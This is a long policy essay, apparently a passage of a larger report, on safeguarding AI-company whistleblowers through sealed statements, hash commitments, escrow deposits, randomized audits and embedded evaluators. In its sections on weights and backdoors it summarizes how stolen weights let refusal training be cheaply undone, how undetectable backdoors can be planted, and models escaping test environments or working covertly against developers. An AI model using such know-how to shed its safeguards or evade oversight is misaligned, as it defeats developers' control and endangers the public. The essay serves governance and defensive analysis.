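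In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. In July, CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that the bill had been held up for unrelated reasons. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's draft. This suggests that the full Senate had not voted on its own version, and that the amendment would need the support of House and Senate negotiators to get into the final text.

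The House Armed Services Committee released that 4,110-page text on 8 December. None of the nine main divisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a title that mentions AI or whistleblowers, but the amendment could still be inside one of them, so its survival is unconfirmed. Congress had not yet passed the bill that day. Smith (2026) wrote in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the two chambers appeared to be "on different paths" because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with a measure to keep the government funded.

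## What changes if the sealed file holds model weights or hazardous findings?

An engineer at an AI company may be able to copy material that is dangerous in itself, such as a model's weights or a working attack method from a safety test. The insurance claims and personnel records in the court cases could embarrass an employer or expose its customers, but nobody could have used them to attack a hospital. If weights or an attack method leak, most of the people harmed will have had no part in the dispute.

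### What a thief could do with the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere escapes these controls. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that someone who has the weights needs only two more things to use a model without restrictions. One is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. Training a leading model costs far more, with one estimate cited by RAND putting Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million.

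Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model, whose weights Meta had published. They spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Today's leading models are bigger and would cost more to alter, but still far less than training a new one.

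A thief can also pass the weights on, and nobody can recall the copies. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and both apparently leaked through outsiders whom the developer had trusted with a copy. The people holding a reporter's file would be in the same position.

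Encrypting the copy prevents all this only while the key stays secret. A thief may have to get past guards, access controls and software that tracks every copy to steal the weights from inside the company, but needs only a hard drive and a key that fits on a slip of paper to steal them from outside. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy.

### Who would come for them

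RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes, with a security level (SL) to match each.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
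| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A drive in a friend's desk would not meet even SL2, which requires a company to keep weights only on servers in guarded data centres. Some developers did not meet that requirement either, because researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, according to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

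Companies have since promised more security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encrypted weights, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access. In August 2026 OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company strengthened the protection of Astra's weights and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that sets such standards.

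Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for any model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet this recommendation independently of what its competitors do. A task force of more than 50 participants is still working out how to reach the higher SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. If a company with a large security team will not guarantee SL4, a reporter with five friends cannot expect to reach it.

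The same controls make it hard for a reporter to copy the weights. RAND put the size of leading models at terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a 100-megabit connection takes about 22 hours. At SL4, special hardware limits how fast data can leave.

An employee who did manage to copy the weights would look like a spy. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI fired him but said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights or source code. The criminal complaint gave no motive (Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Someone caught with a copy of the weights could expect at least as strong a response, even if they called it insurance.

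### Adding the public's loss to the model

In the earlier model, the threat of release deters retaliation only if (p − q) × H > B, where p and q are the chances of release with and without retaliation, H is the employer's loss from release, and B is its gain from retaliating. Now let D be everyone else's loss from release.

D does not appear in the inequality, because the employer does not bear it. For a memo that exposes wrongdoing, D is small and may be negative, since the public gains from reading the memo. For weights or an attack method, D may be much larger than H.

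A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would lose a lot if rivals got it for nothing. That loss would make the weights excellent insurance if releasing them didn't also harm the public. Suppose that H is 100, as before, and D is 10,000. After being fired, the reporter would have to do 10,000 units of harm to the public to do 100 to the company. Someone who copied the model because they thought it was dangerous is very unlikely to do that. The company can work this out, so it will put p close to q and ignore the threat.

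An automatic switch makes the threat more credible but the arrangement more dangerous, because it may release the file even if the company never retaliates. If the probability of such a release, q, is 10% and the release would do 10,000 units of harm, the public's expected loss is 1,000 even when the company is deterred. If retaliation would do the reporter 50 units of harm and the file were certain to prevent it, the deposit would still do more good than harm only if q were below 0.5%.

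In the earlier example, requiring three of five key shares met that standard, with a 0.12% chance of premature release in a year. But a 2% yearly chance of one event exposing every share would raise the public's expected loss to more than 200 a year. If the same shares were kept for ten years, the chance of a leak was about 32% even with independent holders, for an expected loss of about 3,200. These numbers are invented, and D might be much lower for an ordinary model. Still, a file that endangers thousands of people to protect one is worth making only if it is extremely secure.

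A file containing model weights would also attract better-equipped thieves. A company's memos interest journalists, lawyers and perhaps a competitor, whereas a state or criminal group that steals a leading model's weights saves the cost of training one. In the earlier example of paid key holders, an attacker could buy enough key shares to open the file for a little over $3,000. Thieves have good reason to hide the theft, so the reporter might never learn that someone had opened the file. If the file is set to open when the reporter is dismissed, thieves could also trigger it by informing on the reporter to the employer.

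### Findings that fit in someone's head

Hazardous findings are a kind of information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the types he distinguished, a data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information already available, or to its importance.

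A sealed file deters only people who know about it, and merely saying that it exists is too vague to frighten a company. Describing a hazardous finding inside it creates an attention hazard. If a reporter says the file shows how a company's model gets out of its test environment, the threat is more convincing, but attackers also learn that a way out exists and where to start looking, so the reporter has created some of the danger before anyone opens the file.

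Findings are also smaller than weights. An attack method may fit on a page, and a specialist may need to hear only the main idea. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem for RAND, how to protect techniques for building better AI systems. They note that a person can reveal some of these techniques in a brief conversation. They consider such knowledge harder to protect than weights and mainly recommend dividing it up so that few people have all of it.

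A reporter therefore seldom needs a secret copy to preserve a finding. A dismissed engineer who has lost their laptop may remember the method and be able to write it down again for a regulator. But a friend who has read the file also remembers it, and destroying the file does not undo that.

Unlike weights, some findings become harmless once somebody fixes the problem. If a test reveals a flaw in a widely used program, the maker can repair it, but only if someone tells them. A reporter who keeps the flaw sealed as leverage leaves users exposed to anyone else who discovers it, even if the file never opens.

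Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, tells the maker about a flaw at once and normally publishes the details after 90 days if the flaw is still there. This is a conditional release triggered by a deadline. It pressures the maker with little danger to the public, because the maker has all the information from the first day and can fix the flaw. The same approach would be reckless for a problem nobody can fix, such as a new way to make a pathogen more contagious.

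### How long the danger lasts

A sealed copy of a model becomes less dangerous as other developers catch up. RAND notes that guarding particular copies no longer has any value once the developer has made the model public. Much the same is true once somebody else publishes an equally capable model. The world may be no safer by then, but one more copy adds little danger. Rivals can also catch up by learning from a leading model's answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from US models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

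Suppose that releasing a model today would do 100 units of harm, that the harm from a release halves every year, and that the key has a 5% chance of leaking in any year. The expected harm over ten years is about 9.5 units, more than half of it in the first year. If the file instead holds a pathogen design whose release would do 100 units of harm in any year, the expected harm is about 40 units.

A software flaw can stop being dangerous sooner than either, but not as soon as the maker issues a fix. Attackers can still use it against anyone who has not updated their software, which is why RAND's list of attack methods includes flaws that already have a fix.

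Sealed model weights may deter early retaliation better than later retaliation. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey of US employees, the source of the Project On Government Oversight's figures, most reprisals came within three weeks of the disclosure, when the weights would be close to their most dangerous. Lawsuits and exclusion from the field can go on for years, and during that time the company may replace the model and have little reason to fear its release. Memos about what managers knew should deter retaliation for longer, since a scandal can still damage people after the model is obsolete.

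### The nuclear papers under the stove

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. He had also copied documents and notes about US plans for nuclear war from his safe at RAND, where he worked as an analyst. In a 2017 interview, rebroadcast in NPR's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers* (2023), he said he considered the nuclear material more important, but decided to release the Vietnam study first because bombs were falling on Vietnam. He planned to release the nuclear papers after his trial.

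Ellsberg gave the nuclear papers to his brother, who hid them in a compost heap. When the FBI started searching the heap, the brother moved them to a rubbish dump and put them under a big iron stove to mark the spot. That summer Tropical Storm Doria scattered the dump, including the stove. The brother searched on and off for about two years, once with a mechanical digger, but didn't find the papers. They were still missing in 1973, when a judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg and ended the trial he had been waiting out.

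Ellsberg had made several copies of the Vietnam study, but he seems to have had only one set of the nuclear papers, or at least no other that survived. Keeping a single set was a sensible way to stop war plans from spreading, though it meant that one storm could destroy them. Someone who seals model weights faces the same tradeoff. They could protect a harmless file by making more copies, but each extra copy of the weights is another that may leak.

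Much of what alarmed Ellsberg can be stated briefly. Commanders below the president could launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances, and the military calculated that a US first strike would kill 600 million people. Ellsberg could have told the public this in 1971 without releasing the plans or any target lists or launch codes. Officials would probably have denied it, though, and without documents he would have had trouble proving them wrong. By the time he published his account in a 2017 book, the government had declassified some of the material, which helped.

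### Why a store of keys attracts attackers

If many reporters had dangerous material to seal, they might all turn to one well-defended organisation. Cryptographers have debated a similar idea for decades. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) opposed calls for technology companies to guarantee the authorities access to encrypted messages. Its 15 signatories, including Rivest and Schneier, argued that whoever kept the keys would become a concentrated target, because an attacker who stole them could read everything the authorities could.

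In a talk that August, Abelson and colleagues recalled the US government's first attempt, the Clipper chip of 1993. The chip was meant to encrypt phone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. This form of key splitting requires both halves, so one dishonest agency could not have listened in alone, but an attacker would have known which two agencies to steal the halves from. The government eventually abandoned the plan.

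The comparison with an escrow for AI whistleblowers is imperfect. Police want to read messages quickly, often and in secret, which requires a complicated system. An escrow agent would open very few files and could keep its keys in a vault, disconnected from any network. But a few depositors would be enough to make it a target, because a single set of weights could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

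In the 1990s, police warned that they would lose access to evidence unless companies built in a way to read encrypted data. Neumann's *Keys Under Doormats*, a shorter magazine version of the report, notes that police instead found new ways to get vastly more evidence. People investigating an AI company may also be able to do without the most dangerous kind of evidence, but it is less clear that they always will.

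### When only the model would prove it

Some allegations are about the model itself. Suppose an engineer says that the company has built a backdoor into its model, so that a secret input makes it behave differently. An email can show that a manager ordered this, but not that anyone carried out the order or that the backdoor works. The company could retrain or delete the model before an investigator arrives, and it controls the logs that would show what it did. If the model runs only on the company's servers, outsiders cannot take it apart to check, as they could with a car. The argument for taking the weights is that otherwise the only conclusive evidence may stay with the accused company.

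The Volkswagen emissions scandal gives this argument some support. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two diesel Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads than the legal limit. The company admitted the following year that its software recognised official tests and reduced emissions only then. The researchers needed real cars and the freedom to test them in conditions Volkswagen had not chosen, but they did not need the software's code. Similarly, an examiner can check many claims about a model's behaviour without a copy of its weights if they can send it any request and the company does not know which requests are tests.

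That examiner would miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if digital signatures are secure, a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by sending requests. To find it, an examiner would have to look inside the model. Even that may not be enough, because the paper also shows that backdoors in some simpler types of model can stay hidden from someone with the weights and the training data.

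How much access an examiner needs depends on the allegation.

| Allegation | What could prove it | Would an examiner need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers ignored a failed safety test | The test report and emails | No |
| The company hid a dangerous capability | Test logs, and a repeat of the test on the same version | No, if the company must run that version under supervision |
| Customers get a different model from the one the company tested | A check that links the outputs to a particular set of weights | No, if outsiders can trust the check |
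| The model has a backdoor, and the reporter knows the secret input | A demonstration in front of a witness | No |
| The model has a backdoor, and nobody outside knows the secret input | Training records and a study of the model's insides | Probably |
| The company altered or deleted the model to hide something | Logs, backups and the earlier version | Perhaps |

AI companies are building some of the necessary tools themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and a goal of having central records of all the company's critical AI development by January 2027. Both could help an investigator, but the accused company would control them. Anthropic has also promised a proposal by mid-December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators. That access would matter more to a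 whistleblower, because an evaluator could look at the evidence before the company had a reason to change it.

In the cases in the last two rows of the table, an examiner may need the weights, but the reporter does not have to hold them. A court or regulator could order the company to preserve the model and let an expert study it on the company's own servers. The case for making a copy is strongest when there may be no time to get an order, such as when an engineer learns on Friday that the company will delete a model on Saturday.

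Even then, a copy would be weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who has the weights can alter them, as Lermen and colleagues did for less than $200, so the company could claim that the reporter had planted the backdoor. To rebut this, the reporter would need a trustworthy record of the original weights. If the company still had its own copy, an investigator could check it against the same record and would not need the reporter's. The reporter's copy would be essential only if the company had destroyed all the others. A US judge may then let a jury presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, if the company was already expecting a lawsuit and destroyed the evidence to keep it out of court.

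## Can an escrow protect a reporter without holding the dangerous material?

A reporter who leaves the weights and attack methods at the company can still deposit an account of what happened and proof that certain records existed on a certain date. Neither would help anyone carry out an attack. The failures of other arrangements suggest five tests for such a deposit.

- No usable copy of model weights or hazardous findings leaves the company.
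- The worst failure is tolerable, whether a thief opens the file early or nobody ever opens it.
- The trigger fits workplace retaliation, so it can respond to a disputed dismissal as well as to a death.
- The evidence survives, even if the company deletes its own records.
- The arrangement protects the reporter's identity, including after somebody acts on the report.

An insurance file like WikiLeaks' may keep the evidence alive, but it does badly on most of the other tests.

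### Fixing a document without taking it

An engineer can use a hash commitment to make later changes to a company record detectable, without copying the record. The engineer runs a hash program on the file at work and writes down the result, typically 64 digits and letters. If investigators later get the file from the company, they can check it against the hash.

A plain hash gives little secrecy when the content is easy to guess. Suppose a one-line file reads "The model completed 14 of 20 tasks". Anyone who knows the format can hash all 21 possible versions and see which one matches. If the engineer publishes a plain hash of a company document, the company can hash every file on its servers, find the one that matches and check who opened it.

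The engineer can prevent this by adding a salt, which is a random string, to the document before hashing it. A salt of 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible versions, and the company would have to try all of them against each file. The engineer gives the salt only to a lawyer. Investigators will need it to repeat the calculation, so the hash becomes useless if the lawyer loses it.

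A hash doesn't show when it was made. The lawyer can write a date on the envelope, but proof of the date then depends on the lawyer's word. A timestamping service, which receives the hash but not the document, gives better evidence by digitally signing the hash together with the current time.

The engineer has to hash the exact file the company stores. Exporting the same report twice from an online editor can produce two files that look identical but have different hashes, because the software may write the export time into each. Running a hash program on a work computer may leave a trace in the company's logs, though running it is easier to defend than copying the file to a USB stick.

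A match still doesn't prove that the document is true. An engineer could hash an invented memo, and only a matching copy from the company's own records would rule that out, so the hash is useless if the company has destroyed every copy.

### The statement and its recipient

The reporter needs to explain the hashes in a sealed statement, which can be two pages long. It describes what the reporter saw, who else was present and what they decided, and lists the records that would prove it, with file names, version numbers and locations.

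The statement should describe a hazardous finding only by its result, such as "The model scored above the level at which our policy requires extra safeguards." A regulator can ask the company about that result, but an attacker can do almost nothing with it. If a thief steals the statement, the reporter and some colleagues may suffer and the company may lose some confidential information, but the public is in no more danger than before.

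The reporter's instructions name a regulator or a court as the recipient. Unlike a newspaper, either can order the company to produce the records on the list. They can also study a dangerous result without publishing it.

### Who decides that the trigger has occurred

A machine can't judge whether a dismissal is retaliation, so a person has to. This could be the reporter's lawyer, or a panel of, say, a retired judge, an employment lawyer and a former AI researcher. The panel can't easily hear the company's side, because asking the company would reveal the deposit. This would be a serious flaw if the panel published the file, but it matters less if the file goes to a regulator, who can hear the company before deciding anything.

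How sure the panel needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a failed release would do 10 units of harm and a premature release would do L. If r is the probability that the dismissal was retaliation, the panel should release the file when r × 10 is greater than (1 − r) × L, which means

r > L / (L + 10)

For a statement that goes confidentially to a regulator, L might be 1, and the panel should release it if the chance of retaliation is above 9%. For model weights, L might be 10,000, and the panel would have to be 99.9% sure of retaliation, which nobody could be about a disputed dismissal. A human judge is therefore a workable trigger only if the file contains nothing very dangerous.

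The panel also needs a time limit, perhaps 14 days, so that it cannot fail the reporter by delaying its decision. The instructions should set a date on which the statement goes to the regulator regardless, because the danger may be real even if the company treats the reporter well.

### Deposits by the company

The company may delete the originals before anyone asks for them, so someone else should keep copies. The software industry has long used a similar arrangement called source-code escrow. A supplier gives an independent agent a program's source code, the text that programmers need to repair it. The agent releases the code to the customer if a specified event occurs, usually that the supplier goes bankrupt or fails to maintain the program.

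An AI company could similarly pay an independent holder to keep drafts of its safety reports, its test logs and a record of who approved each release. The holder should not receive the weights, or any log that contains a working attack method. The company would keep those in its own secure storage and deposit only their hashes, which are 64 characters long even for terabytes of weights. If a regulator later tested a model on the company's servers, it could compare the model's hash with the deposited one to check that it was the right version.

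*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar storage for checking compliance with treaties. Companies would keep sensitive records themselves, encrypted in a physically secure data centre. To limit storage, an outside inspector could use a list of hashes to choose which records the company must keep, without seeing the data. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model on it, so expense is a poor reason for refusing.

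SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003) describes well-known weaknesses of source-code escrow. Customers often treat the agreement as an afterthought and sign the supplier's standard form. The deposit may then be out of date or too incomplete to build a working program from, and nobody may have checked it. The supplier may have agreed to release the code in only a few situations, and may still have the right to challenge the release in those. If nobody pays the agent's fee, the agent can end the agreement.

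An AI company could exploit any of these weaknesses, for example by depositing the final safety report without the drafts or letting the payments lapse after a dispute. Some of the remedies SCL suggests would also apply here, including automatic deposits with each new version, regular checks of the contents, and a right for the customer to pay the fee.

A business that buys software has a contract and can sue to get the code, but an AI company's staff and the public have no such contract. The company could cancel the deposit unless a regulator were a party to the agreement or a law required the deposit.

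Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, questioned whether software buyers needed these agreements at all, partly because agents so rarely release anything. He also criticised the terms on which agents handle confidentiality and liability. Rare releases matter less here, because the deposit is useful even if nobody opens it. A company that knows someone else has the drafts gains less from deleting its own copies.

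### One case from start to finish

Suppose that in February, a researcher at a Californian AI company tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Draft 6 of the safety report states that the model crossed the company's own warning threshold. Draft 7 leaves the test out. A manager explains in a message that the result was "not robust" and can go in the next report. The researcher objects by email and gets no reply.

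On 2 March, the researcher computes salted hashes of both drafts, the test log and the manager's message, and copies the hashes onto paper. That evening the researcher takes the paper and the salts, but no company files, to a lawyer and writes a statement in the lawyer's office. The lawyer hashes the statement with a separate salt and has a timestamping service sign all five hashes.

The researcher and the lawyer agree that the lawyer will send everything to the state attorney general if the company dismisses or demotes the researcher and the lawyer thinks the objection was plausibly a reason. If that hasn't happened by 2 September, the lawyer will send it anyway. The deposit is easier to defend under US trade-secret law than one addressed to the press, because the only outside recipient is an official. Setting a condition for its release still carries some legal risk.

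On 6 July, the company dismisses the researcher, citing a reorganisation, and cuts off the researcher's access that morning. The lawyer notes that nobody else on the team has lost their job and that the researcher had a good performance review in January. Within a week, the lawyer decides that retaliation is plausible.

The attorney general, and nobody else, then receives the statement, the hashes with their salts, the signed timestamps and a request to order the company to preserve the listed records. The lawyer does not warn the company, which might otherwise delete the drafts before the order arrives.

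The timestamp shows that the statement existed on 2 March, so the company can't argue that the researcher invented the story after losing the job. If the company hands over draft 6 and the hash matches, that draft is the version the researcher saw. Comparing it with draft 7 shows that the result disappeared. The researcher's email, if the company still has it, shows that the manager knew about the objection. This matters because the company can hardly have retaliated for an objection it didn't know about.

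None of this proves that the result was correct or that the manager was wrong to remove it. Even specialists with good access can disagree about such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the invented case, the attorney general would probably need an expert to repeat the test on the same version of the model.

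The deposit doesn't prove that the dismissal was retaliation either. The lawyer only had to find that claim plausible, but a court would want evidence about who decided to dismiss the researcher and why.

The plan could also fail if the company automatically deletes drafts after 90 days. Draft 6 would then have been deleted in May, leaving no file to check against the hash. The attorney general would have only a dated statement and the names of colleagues to interview. An independent holder paid by the company would still have the draft, if the company had deposited it.

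The most serious drawback is the delay. The attorney general learned about the test four months late, and the company may have launched the model in the meantime. A careful lawyer would have asked on 2 March whether reporting the danger could wait. If it could not, the researcher should have reported it that day instead of relying on a trigger.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Content held | Trigger | Recipient | Worst failure | Retaliation it may deter |
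|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance file | Anything, often unredacted | Usually vague, such as harm to the owner | Everyone | The key leaks, exposing people or spreading a dangerous tool | Killing or kidnapping |
| Split-key switch | Any file, with the key in shares | Missed check-ins or a date | Whoever the owner chose | Holders collude, or too few can be reached | Killing or secret detention |
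| Matching escrow | Reports | Enough similar reports | An authority or a lawyer | A false match exposes reporters, or no match arrives | Singling out one reporter |
| Lawyer-held statement with hashes | A statement, hashes and salts | A lawyer or panel finds retaliation plausible, or a date arrives | A named regulator or court | A thief exposes the reporter, or the company has deleted the originals | Dismissal or demotion after a recorded objection |
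| Company-funded deposit | Drafts, logs and hashes of model versions | A regulator's or court's order | The regulator, court or its expert | The deposit is incomplete, or a thief gets confidential records | Little directly, but it discourages destroying evidence |

The lawyer-held statement and the company-funded deposit work best together because the reporter's hashes can reveal a gap in the deposit. If the holder has draft 7 but nothing that matches the hash of draft 6, investigators know to ask for draft 6.

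### When the regulator's response exposes the reporter

A lawyer can keep a client's name secret, and Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports through lawyers. But a company can often work out the name from what the office does next. For example, if the researcher still worked at the company when the attorney general asked for draft 6, managers would only have to list the people who had read it.

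In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) suggest that auditors should choose whom to audit partly at random. An audited company then can't be sure whether it was chosen because of a report or by chance.

In Richter and Kusner's model, an auditor receives reports about several targets and chooses one to audit in each round. The company knows how the auditor chooses, sees every choice and knows about every other report. It wants to find out whether one particular report exists. Richter and Kusner require that filing this report change the probability of any set of audit sequences by at most a small number, δ.

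To see what this guarantees, suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee reported it. It adopts some rule for deciding, from the audits it sees, whether the employee did. Let t be the chance that the rule accuses the employee if they did report, and f the chance that it accuses them if they did not. The company is right with probability

½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f)

The difference t − f can't exceed δ, so watching the audits improves the company's chance of being right by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1, the chance rises from 50% to no more than 55%. A company that starts out more certain, in either direction, gains less. If someone files k reports, the limit rises to kδ/2, so four reports could raise the chance to as much as 70%. The bound is an average, so an unusual sequence of audits could still point strongly to one person.

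The obvious way to randomise, which is to audit a random target some of the time and the most-reported target otherwise, works badly. When no other reports exist, a single report puts its target at the top of the list, so the auditor must choose at random almost every time to hide that report. With ten targets and δ at 0.1, at least 89% of the choices must be random. The auditor would then pick the most-reported target at most 20% of the time, however many reports there were, compared with 10% by pure chance.

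Richter and Kusner instead add random noise to the number of reports about each target, and the auditor picks the target with the highest noisy total. After an audit, the count for that target resets to zero. The auditor can see a large lead despite the noise, but not a lead of one report.

For a single choice among ten targets, with δ at 0.1, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about four reports. If the other nine targets have no reports, the auditor picks a target with ten reports about 81% of the time and a target with one report about 14% of the time, slightly above the 10% expected by chance.

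This is a serious limitation at AI companies, where only one or two people may know about a danger. The method protects a lone reporter largely by letting the auditor ignore the report. It would work better for a long-running problem that many people notice than for the removed test result, which the attorney general would want to pursue at once.

Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations because they could not get data from real audits. They assume that the auditor keeps the reports secret, and they warn that the guarantee does not cover leaked access logs or audits with too narrow a scope. For example, a regulator that chooses a company at random but then asks only for draft 6 loses the benefit of choosing at random. It would have to request every draft of every recent safety report.

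### Letting staff speak to inspectors

An inspector can also hide a reporter by talking to all relevant employees. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send these employees to a nearby building that the inspectors secure. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so a company could not identify a reporter by the length of the conversation.

Their proposals also limit what staff may reveal. The company and the inspectors would agree in advance that employees can describe possible violations in general terms and suggest where to look. Employees could not transfer models, data or code, except through technology that keeps the material confidential. The two sides would also agree on what the inspectors may ask, and employees could tell the company if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

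In one version, the company loads its official claims onto a supervised computer, and employees check the ones related to their work. Representatives of both sides watch the room but can't see the screen. The inspectors may take away a hash of the claims to confirm that the company makes the same ones elsewhere. The researcher in the invented case could check the company's list of tests and report that one was missing, without copying anything or waiting for a trigger.

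Baker and colleagues designed this for agreements between states, and it needs the company's cooperation. They count at least 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a large violation could have many witnesses. But a company might let only a few loyal people know about the violation, and AI may reduce the number of staff it needs.

### Evaluators inside the company

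In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their role would include reporting incidents and checking that the company kept its safety commitments, according to the pledge as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge. Lau and colleagues report that on 29 September the leaders of six companies, including Google and Meta, also signed a White House accord promising independent external auditors and a committee to review the auditors' findings.

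An evaluator inside the company could read draft 6 and repeat the test without taking any material out. An employee worried about the report could tell the evaluator where to look. This arrangement would meet the first of the five tests better than any deposit.

Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, who were using company equipment and workspace.

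The public still sees only part of what the evaluators see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Readers therefore know evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it supports.

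On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers.

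Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But asking for confirmation may show OpenAI what an employee said and, in a small team, which employee said it. The disputed firing of Korbak, who dealt with METR for OpenAI, suggests that talking to an evaluator can be risky in any case.

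SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An employee might reasonably hesitate to confide in someone who may know their manager. In September, California enacted two laws that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. These systems could eventually make evaluators less dependent on the companies, but an employee cannot yet rely on them.

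Outside recipients can also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses. If a recipient like this held only statements and hashes, a successful attack could expose reporters but would not give the attackers a model.

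### What the safer designs give up

A confidential letter to a regulator is less frightening to a company than a threat to publish. In the earlier model, deterrence depends on how much retaliation raises the chance of release, p − q, and on the company's loss from release, H. The lawyer-held statement may reduce both. Its contents reach the regulator on a fixed date even without retaliation, which brings q close to p. H may also be small. California's SB 53, for example, limits fines to $1 million per violation, a minor expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

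The statement also can't deter a company that doesn't know about it, and announcing it would bring back the legal risks of a threat. It could deter without an announcement if such deposits were common. Suppose one employee in three had made one, with no fixed release date, and the company could not tell which employees had. If dismissing a depositor raised the chance of release by 80 percentage points, dismissing any one employee would raise it by about 27 points on average. The company's expected loss would then exceed a benefit of 20 if H were 100, but not if H were 50.

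A strong regulator could make H much larger. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines imposed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023. A company might fear an agency with that record more than a newspaper article. But the agency has to exist before the reporter makes the deposit, and it needs staff who can understand the evidence.

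Beri and Baker think that sorting through reports requires adequate staff and funding, and that handling reports well attracts more of them. An office that received the researcher's envelope would need someone who could read a test log, arrange a new test and judge the manager's explanation. Specialists may struggle with this too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to test whether advanced AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or refute.

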